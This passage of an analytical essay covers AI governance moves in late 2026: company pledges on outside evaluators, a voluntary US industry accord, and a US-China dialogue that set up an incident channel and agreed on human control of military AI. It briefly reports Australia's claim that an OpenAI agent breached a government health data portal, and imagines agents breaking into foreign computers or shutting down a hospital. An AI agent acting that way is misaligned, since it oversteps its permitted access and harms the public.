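In July the letter *Pacing the Frontier* urged joint restraint. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps towards it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI.

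This exchange comes closer to reciprocity than the pauses do, because Anthropic cooperated first and a direct competitor promised to do the same. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than halting training, and neither company took the more demanding second step on its own. The promise could still matter later, because if evaluators can tell outsiders within weeks that a company has broken a joint limit, the company gains less by cheating, as in the repeated games.

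Three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg took a different view, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. In his view, each company can judge for itself when to wait. That works only if the company, rather than others, bears most of the damage from releasing too early.

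Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more alarmed in an essay on 22 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than they are. He urged researchers to leave their "default path", but in VOA's account he did not commit Meta to anything.

The American government's main contribution was a voluntary accord that Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord has no legal force, although NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

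An outside auditor would partly fix the main fault that Wang and colleagues found in the earlier commitments, the lack of any means of monitoring. They also recommended that companies report publicly within about six months on what they had done to keep each promise. By that standard, the first reports on the accord would be due at the end of March 2027. Until auditors or companies publish such reports, the accord is evidence only of what its signatories are willing to say.

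### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the dialogue later that month in Washington. The governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

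Neither statement sets limits on AI development, and even the incident channel would require further steps from both governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Triolo thinks a likely case is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

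Both sides would gain from a warning that keeps an accident from looking like an attack, just as both ships gain from the rule for meeting head-on. But a government may not want to reveal what its companies' systems can do, or admit that those companies have lost control of one. A channel between two countries also leaves out others, such as Australia, which said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals.

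On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to a real constraint. The governments set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

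Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of the agreement is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" military actions. VOA points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An outsider who watched a missile strike could hardly tell whether an officer had made the decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

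The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their technological lead. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

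Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that narrow deals like this one are to be expected, because governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate, and governments will reopen any broad bargain each time they discover a new danger or benefit. The EU's AI Act nearly failed in this way after AI became politically important and senior politicians took over from the officials who had drafted it. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, Leicht expects agreements to follow crises, but he recommends preparing short, separate proposals for when crises occur. The incident channel fits his account, since the two governments agreed on it about two months after the Hugging Face attack. But one case is weak support, and the governments had other reasons to want a result from a state visit.

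The AI talks are also tied to trade. The Chinese commerce ministry places them within its trade consultations with the United States, and Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round. This gives each side something else to lose if it walks out, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and its future is likely to depend on Trump and Xi's next meeting, planned for mid-December in Miami.
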